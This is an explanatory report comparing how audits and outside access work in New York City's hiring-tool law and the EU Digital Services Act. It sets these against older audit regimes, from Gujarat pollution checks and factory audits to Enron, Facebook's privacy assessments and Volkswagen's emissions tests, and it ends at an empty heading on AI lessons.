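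The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the audits' quality, data, methods and public posting, and the auditors' independence. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carried out the HireVue audits with the identical results and would gain customers from stricter enforcement. The department had made little use of its written procedure for these reviews or of the city's technology office, which it could have called on.

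The department otherwise waited for complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. One operator told a caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

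Even a working helpline would have caught few violations, because an employer that ignores the law sends no notice, so its applicants have no reason to suspect that a program rejected them. Applicants also have no right to sue under Local Law 144.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and did not have the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had checked only companies that had published an audit, which could not show how many others should have. It had taken the names of these 32 companies from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled.

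The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and make more use of interviews, system documents and demonstrations of the tools. If it does, city officials may see more of a tool than the hired auditors did. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations nobody had reported, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

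Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the law does allow such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them.

### What changed in 2026

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that the department has a new research and analytics division. Among other steps, the firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Much of the department's recent activity, though, has concerned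 prices and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could include this one.

The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's 2026 follow-up on the city government's management of AI found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. But the list may have grown only because agencies are buying more tools, and its length doesn't show how many they left out.

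### The case for a flawed first attempt

Defenders of Local Law 144 can fairly say that New York went first, with no earlier law to copy and no established auditing profession to draw on. Before 2023, an applicant could learn almost nothing about how a hiring tool treated different groups, but by the end of 2024 a public dataset contained 116 audits. Outsiders used them to find the missing data and the random scores, and the state auditors used them to show that the city was not doing its job. None of this would have been possible if employers had sent their audits confidentially to an office that did not read them.

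Wright and colleagues, who are critical of the law, think its most useful effect may have been inside companies. Employers had to measure what their tools did and ask whether they needed them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That could reduce discrimination by software, but the recruiters who replace it may be just as biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

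The public data can't show whether hiring became fairer, because the employers with the worst results had the most reason not to publish them. Even a steady rise in the published ratios might mean only that more of these employers were withholding their results.

Two proposed changes to the law would require no new auditing technique. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any tool that reduces an applicant to a score or rank, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool. Using a tool without a registered audit would then be a violation that an inspector could prove.

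## What has the EU's Digital Services Act shown about audits and researcher access?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors the right of access that New York's hiring law left out. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to their data. Researchers whom the platforms do not pay have a separate right to data. Both rights cover recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts and videos each person sees.

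The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission designates and supervises these services. The services must identify and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content, harm to minors and damage to elections (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

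Suppose that teenagers who watch one dieting clip on a video app start to see more and more clips about extreme weight loss. The act offers three ways for an outsider to look into this:

| Route | Who gets in | What they can see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | An audit firm | All relevant data, the premises, and staff's answers to questions | The platform hires the firm |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers with no commercial interest | Data already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts | The platform |
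| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers, whom a regulator has approved | Non-public data, such as the record of what the app recommended to whom | A national regulator |

### What Article 37 gives an auditor

Under the Digital Services Act, a platform chooses its own auditor but may not obstruct or unduly influence the audit. The Act's text, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars firms that have a conflict of interest or have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit. Even so, most of the first auditors were large accountancy firms, many of which already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

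For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the overall opinion is anything other than "positive", the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable, according to the wording reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the measures, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators get the full text, a right that Illinois officials do not expressly have.

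In the dieting case, an auditor could ask for the viewing histories of several thousand teenage accounts, read the company's own experiments on the feed and question the engineers. The Act provides a legal basis for the kind of contextual access Casper and colleagues wanted.

### What the audits concluded

Nineteen services published the first audits in late 2024. Three accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The consultancy FTI audited X (formerly Twitter). Wikipedia's auditor was Holistic AI, which also audited hiring tools in New York.

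In the second round of audits, a year later, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). One failed duty is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Of the opinions on individual duties, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and only 6% were negative. The most common failure was in telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision, a duty on which 43% of services got a negative opinion. Two more services, the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published an audit by December 2025.

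The share of negative opinions had been 11% in the first round, and KPMG describes the change as a steady improvement. KPMG is one of the auditors, and the figures may have changed for reasons unrelated to the platforms' behavior. Four services were new, and auditors did not all count the same way. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty within the article, so one failure could count several times.

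Companies began publishing the third round in November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI, the auditor paid by the pornography site Pornhub, found for the second year in a row that the site was failing to protect minors. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. The public can therefore read a clear disagreement between a company and its auditor, which neither California's law nor New York City's reliably produces.

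### The duties that auditors skipped

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the central ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. EY explained that the Commission was already investigating Facebook on these points and might hold important evidence that EY had not seen.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for this practice. Under the act, the auditor's task is to assess compliance, and no auditor can know what someone else may later discover. EY confirmed that Meta, Facebook's owner, had cooperated fully, so a lack of access was not the obstacle. Albert traces the practice to guidance from an industry coalition to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong, and suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. That risk is real, but the practice means that the duties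 where compliance is most in doubt may get the least auditing.

The duties that EY did not assess for Facebook, and KPMG did not assess for TikTok, included giving researchers access to public data. In the second round of audits, no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on researcher access, though KPMG notes that limited testing and the Commission's investigations restricted what auditors could conclude. The audits did not show how much trouble researchers were having with access.

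### Letting the platform define the test

An auditor has to decide what the law's vague words require. For example, the act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content, but does not define "frequently". Holznagel expected the auditors to interpret such words. EY's report on Facebook instead repeated the law's wording and used Meta's own definitions where they existed. The contract between EY and Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

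Meta defined "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, and seven led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. EY could check whether Meta applied this rule but did not ask whether seven was too many. The bank from the earlier examples would have the same advantage if it could tell its consultant how large a gap between districts counts as bias.

Audits can also be inconsistent. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms that influencers commonly use, to see how auditors had checked the rules on labelling paid posts. The auditors interpreted the rules differently and tested compliance more or less rigorously, yet they found all eight platforms compliant.

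Holznagel sees some value in the reports because they revealed definitions that platforms had kept private. Outsiders can now argue that Meta's threshold of seven violations is too lenient. But this benefit comes from disclosure, and a law could have made Meta publish the number without hiring an auditor.

### How far auditors tested the algorithms

The act requires auditors to be technically competent, including in auditing algorithms. EY inspected documentation and code for YouTube's recommendation system and confirmed that the main factors behind recommendations matched the ones YouTube had published.

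EY therefore had more than black-box access but used it for a narrow purpose. In the dieting case, the same check might show that the app had correctly listed viewing time as a factor in its recommendations, but it would not show how many weight-loss clips the app gives a 14-year-old after the first one. EY wrote that it offered no opinion or "any form of assurance" about how the platform had designed its algorithms, ran them or kept watch over them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

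EY explained that algorithms may carry their programmers' biases and may not work as intended. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to investigate them. The Commission's detailed audit rules are partly to blame, since they require auditors to test an algorithm only when they have "reasonable doubts" after other checks. Holznagel argues that years of research, journalism and whistleblowing about these feeds should have given any auditor such doubts.

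For the broader duty to assess risks, the auditors mostly checked that a process existed. EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score each risk's likelihood and severity, but apparently did not estimate any risk itself. Albert found that several reports recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. Those reports did not consider whether a particular feature should have had one.

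*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all nineteen first-round audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Outsiders use this data, such as how many posts a platform removed, to judge the platform.

The auditors' caution in the first year was partly excusable. Nobody had settled what a good assessment of risks to elections looks like, and an accountancy firm that set its own standard might have been accused of making law. Caution was also easier for firms that hoped to win the same contract the next year.

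### What happened to a critical auditor

FTI's first audit of X went against the coalition's guidance by giving conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. Some of these conclusions were negative. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data-related risks separately, but never gave FTI that assessment.

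X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the coalition. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation, and in KPMG's comparison, none of its individual opinions on X was negative.

As this case shows, a platform can drop a critical auditor without penalty, because the act sets strict rules on who may be an auditor but leaves the choice to the platform. But one case does not prove that critics usually lose their clients. Only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds, and Pornhub kept FTI after a bad report. Replacing an auditor can also be innocent, and other European laws require companies to rotate auditors so that the two do not grow too close.

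### Getting public data under Article 40(12)

Social media used to be easier for researchers to study. Meta's CrowdTangle tool let journalists and academics see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in August 2024 and offered approved researchers a more restricted replacement. X also began charging high prices for data.

Article 40(12) requires designated services to give researchers public data to study systemic risks, in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the platform and do not need to work at a university. In the dieting case, they could count how many weight-loss clips people post and view, but not tell which ones the app had pushed to teenagers, because only the platform has data on who saw each clip and why.

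The platform also decides whether to approve the application. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Access to Platform Data and the DSA* found that most platforms wrote their own application forms and added conditions that the law does not contain. Bruns records in notes on conference presentations that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Some of these figures come from the companies and some from researchers who chose to report their experience.

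Approval doesn't guarantee good data either. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe TikTok's research interface as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". A researcher who receives 10,000 posts through a platform's interface cannot easily tell whether another 2,000 are missing. One check is scraping, which here means using a program to copy some of the same posts from the public website. A platform that bans scraping therefore prevents researchers from using the best test of its data.

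### Getting non-public data under Article 40(4)

The right to non-public data goes much further. It can cover recommendation histories and internal documents, according to a guide from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. Researchers have also asked for results from experiments in which platforms show different users different versions of a feature. With this material, the researchers in the dieting case could compare what the app recommended to teenagers before and after they watched the first clip.

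Researchers could not use this right until the end of October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The process works like this:

1. **Application.** The researcher specifies the risk, the data and the period, and explains how to keep the data secure. An application can go to the regulator in the researcher's own country, which gives a non-binding opinion, or straight to the one where the platform is established. For most platforms that is Ireland.
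2. **Vetting.** The platform's home regulator decides, normally within 80 working days. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, lists seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, adequate security, a need for the exact data requested and a promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. **Request to the platform.** If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which is a legal order to supply the data.
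4. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative. The regulator then decides, and the platform can also seek mediation or appeal.
5. **Access.** The researcher works with the data under the agreed safeguards. The regulator can withdraw access at any time, as the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* points out.

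This design removes the audits' main weakness, because the platform does not choose the examiner, pay for the work or set the question. But hardly anyone has got past the second step.

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the first day, 28 October 2025. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for user reports, internal moderation guidelines, and public posts that TikTok's interface did not reliably provide. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, so the subject was a reasonable one.

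The Irish regulator refused the team's data request on 19 February 2026, finding that the team had failed on five of the seven points. It found that they had not justified the data and dates they asked for, or explained well enough how they would protect the data. They had also not proved that they worked at a research organisation. All of them had full-time university jobs, but they sent documents in a language the regulator does not accept. Two members of the team had earlier taken part in a trial of the procedure.

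They accept much of the blame because they wrote something like a grant proposal, when the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a court challenge. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Strict checks make sense for data about what millions of people watch, but that advice is easier to follow for a large university with lawyers available than for a small research group or a charity.

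Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted researchers' data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had still not approved any in mid-September, according to a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns cites in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). This access route had therefore produced no findings about any platform almost eleven months after it opened.

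Access is difficult partly because researchers have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller described the catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial. A researcher who does not know that an app records how long each teenager pauses on a clip will not think to ask for that data, and a vague request fails the necessity test. A study that compares several platforms also needs a separate application for each one.

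### What the Commission enforced

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first decision that a company had broken the act. One of the three violations concerned researchers' access to public data. X had set restrictive eligibility rules and tight quotas, reviewed applications slowly and banned scraping, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* summarises. The Commission also decided that a platform may not use high prices to restrict research, reject researchers for their location or affiliation, or forbid scraping in its terms.

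That decision gives researchers something more specific to rely on than the text of Article 40, but it may be overturned. X has challenged the fine in court, and the US government announced in September 2026 that it would support X's case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

X has meanwhile agreed to change, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan and gave it six months to carry it out, according to the Portuguese outlet Executive Digest (*Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). The deadline falls in January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation and at least two years after any 2024 election that researchers wanted to study with X's data.

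In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also made access to public data too burdensome. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer before any decision. The Commission has since accepted binding commitments from Meta, but Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) describes commitments on how users report illegal content. The Commission's announcement adds that they also cover how users challenge moderation decisions. AliExpress has made commitments that include access for researchers.

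The Commission went further than the auditors on algorithms. In the first round of audits, KPMG reached no conclusion on whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. In November 2026 the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission can demand explanations of an algorithm and, unlike an auditor, doesn't depend on the company for its next contract.

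Some researchers have gone to court instead of waiting for the Commission. In February 2025 the campaign group Democracy Reporting International won an urgent order from a Berlin court for X's public data on the German election, and X then contested the order. Peers writes that the case law has not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the act against platforms in court. If they can, a researcher could get an answer from a judge before an election is over. No Commission investigation has produced one that quickly.

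### Which route gave outsiders more

Auditors have seen far more of the platforms than researchers have. They inspected code, internal policies and records, while vetted researchers had received no non-public data by September 2026. The audits also produced thousands of pages that anyone can read, including some findings the platforms would have preferred not to publish.

Access to public data has been more useful, though, for learning how an algorithm affects people, despite the many refusals. Approved researchers can choose their own question, test it on actual posts and publish an answer the platform dislikes. Most auditors had enough access to do better work than these researchers but did not use it, because the rules let them rely on the platform's definitions and skip the hardest subjects.

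Vetted access could overtake both once regulators start to approve applications. It is the only one of the three routes that gives inside data to an examiner the platform does not control. But it gives access to data rather than to the running system, so a researcher who can study what the feed recommended last year might still be unable to test how it would respond to a new kind of user.

### Whether the act covers general-purpose AI

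The act has no category for AI models or chatbots, but the Commission has begun to apply it to them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because the chatbot also searches the web. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated under the act. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, says OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

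OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains. It will then have to assess systemic risks, hire an auditor and answer requests from researchers. If its first audit follows the same timetable as those of services designated earlier, the public will probably see it in early 2028. A vetted researcher could ask for records of how ChatGPT answered questions about an election, but would have to overcome serious privacy objections because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post publicly.

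It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI could argue that the duties apply only when the chatbot searches the web, not when it answers from its training alone, and no court has ruled on that. The act also covers AI features inside platforms the Commission has already designated. For example, the Commission is investigating X over sexual images of real people that its chatbot, Grok, may have generated without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X, in its 2026 risk assessment, treated such images mostly as a danger from AI content made elsewhere.

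These audit and access rules do not cover a model that a company sells to other businesses, so they would not help anyone examine the language model behind the bank's customer chatbot. The Commission would have to evaluate that model under its separate AI Act powers. The duties for very large services also do not apply to a chatbot with 10 million European users, however capable or dangerous it is.

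## What do audit requirements in older industries show?

New York's employers and Europe's largest platforms choose and pay the auditors who examine them. Polluting factories, clothing suppliers and listed companies have done the same for much longer, so there is more evidence about the results, including one randomised experiment.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a private audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

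Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that, in practice, plants could buy a report for as little as $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them.

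Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a new system. It ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
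- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the researchers had the colleges check a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than a very low one.

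Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement probably didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the exact middle to being cleaner than 58% of the others. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report, reduced their pollution the most. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit would probably have achieved much less under New York City's hiring law, where a bad ratio has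 no consequence.

The plants got all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can take a higher fee and still skip the work if nobody repeats the measurements, and even with repeat measurements, auditors would still gain customers from a reputation for leniency unless they were assigned at random. Illinois has adopted only part of this package. It bans fees that depend on an auditor's findings but lets the developer choose the auditor.

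Checking a fifth of the work is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If each visit has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has an 89% chance that someone will repeat at least one of those visits.

### Factory audits in supply chains

International brands rarely own the factories that make their goods, so they pay for "social audits" of working conditions or require suppliers to do so. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits that one large firm carried out at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the brand did. Brands aren't neutral either, but they want auditors to find problems such as locked fire exits before journalists do.

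Along with payment, the makeup of the audit team influenced how many violations it reported. Auditors with less experience or less training reported fewer. Managers at audit firms told the researchers that experience teaches auditors techniques such as detecting child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit. All-male teams also reported fewer violations, as did teams with a member who had audited the same factory before. A returning auditor may look at the same things as last time, or may have grown friendly with the managers.

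These findings are correlations, and nobody went back to the factories to check whether the audits were accurate. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, and a longer list of violations may only reflect a stricter auditor. But the Gujarat experiment, which did include repeat measurements, also suggests that auditors report fewer problems when the factories they audit pay them.

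Two disasters show different ways a factory audit can fail. In 2012, a fire in a Pakistani factory killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short and colleagues recount that auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under a standard that forbids those hazards. The following year, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 factory workers. At least two of the garment factories inside had passed social audits, but those audits covered working conditions and did not test whether the building was structurally sound.

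Better auditors might have prevented the deaths in Pakistan. At Rana Plaza, even an honest and well-paid auditor could have checked every item on the list and missed the structural danger, because the list did not cover it. After the collapse, many retailers signed a legally binding agreement to fund structural and fire-safety repairs at their Bangladeshi suppliers. An Illinois auditor could likewise miss a danger that the developer's framework leaves out.

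### Company accounts

Financial auditing is the model for many proposals to audit AI, because it has compulsory access, professional standards and penalties. American companies with publicly traded shares must file audited accounts every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The SEC does not accept accounts without an auditor's opinion, and an auditor cannot give one if the company refuses to show it the records, so companies have a strong reason to give auditors access. Auditors also have a reason to look carefully, because investors can sue them if the accounts behind a new share sale turn out to be false, unless the auditors can show that they took reasonable care.

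The energy company Enron was subject to these rules and still hid enormous debts until it collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services, so a partner who upset Enron risked losing both fees. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and within a year the firm had stopped auditing public companies.

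The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. But the company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors, but that the act did not require it.

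PCAOB inspectors go through the files of selected audits and publish how often the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
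| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Smaller firms often do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how often audits in general fall short. A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. The auditor may have approved correct figures without checking them properly.

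EY attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the improvement extends beyond the biggest firms. But *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. The combined rate for the top four firms in the table fell from 20% to 8% in a year, while the earlier trend would have put it between 14% and 17%. By the post's calculation, a drop that large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

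The post admits that its suspicion is speculative. The same four firms had a rate of only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so a single-digit rate isn't wildly out of line. But other signs suggest a milder regulator. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 disciplinary cases that the PCAOB completed against auditors in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five afterwards. Regulators from 52 jurisdictions have found faults in more of the audits they inspected since 2022, according to the survey in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

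Outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps discussions between the firms, the PCAOB and the SEC confidential. They do have a yearly figure to argue over, but nobody publishes a comparable one for the firms that audit hiring tools in New York or platforms in Europe.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy. The 2012 settlement required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside professional assess the program every two years. Facebook hired the accountancy firm PwC.

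PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, according to the opinion quoted in Black America Web's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018). But the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data without permission from 2014 to 2016, according to *FOIA Cases* by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained PwC's assessments. The estimated number of people affected later rose to 87 million. Facebook had learned of the data transfer well before PwC finished its work, and it is unclear whether the company told PwC.

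The assessment could miss this because PwC carried it out as an "attestation", in which a company's managers write statements about what the company does, called assertions, and list the procedures that support them. The assessor then tests those procedures. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said that nine assertions and 61 procedures defined its programme. PwC's opinion was therefore "based upon" the programme described in "Management's Assertion", as quoted in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

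Suppose the bank from the earlier examples had to have its protections against bias assessed this way. It could assert that it trains its loan officers on discrimination and that a manager reviews every complaint. The assessor could inspect the training records, read a sample of complaint files and truthfully report that both procedures worked. If the bank had never listed comparing approval rates between districts as one of its procedures, the assessor would not test it, and the gap would not appear in the report.

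The lawyer Megan Gray called such assessments circular in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). In effect, a company asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify that it is. Gray also found that Facebook and Google had used their own checklists instead of the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles, and that the assessors apparently never traced where users' data went. One of the seven points in Google's assessment was that the company had employees working on privacy.

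PwC tested Facebook's procedures rather than relying entirely on the company's word, but Facebook chose what the assessment included. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, PwC appeared to concede to The New York Times that this kind of assessment lets companies set the terms on which they are judged.

The relationship between the FTC, Facebook and PwC was also a problem. When the FTC asked in 2015 how the assessment had treated companies that Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded the answer to the agency.

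PwC reached the opposite conclusion in its next assessment of Facebook, which it submitted in 2019 while the FTC was investigating the scandal. By then, the public already knew about a failure that PwC had missed. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found the company had no adequate procedure for dealing with privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders.

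The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for the company's assessor. Under the new order, only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must hand over all relevant privacy information, and the assessor may not rely solely on what management says. The FTC now also requires other companies' assessors to do their own testing and fact-gathering, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *You Settled With FTC Now Comes Consent Decree*.

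An assessment under the stronger order did report gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy improvements (MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*). This may mean the new rules worked, though any assessor would have been careful with Facebook by then. The public learned much less than the FTC because the released version had whole paragraphs blacked out (MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*).

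### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official American emissions tests for years. In these tests, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

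The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary traffic. The group expected the American versions to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 the engineers put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

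The engineers had only the access any driver has and did not need Volkswagen's permission. They could show that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars, which California's air regulator then tested again. In September 2015, more than a year after the engineers published their results, the company admitted using the software. At the time, regulators were threatening not to approve its next models for sale. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

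Engineers with no inside access found the first evidence, and Volkswagen explained it only after a regulator could withhold something the company badly wanted. If the engineers had depended on Volkswagen for the cars they tested, the company could have refused or supplied specially prepared ones.

### How far these lessons apply to AI

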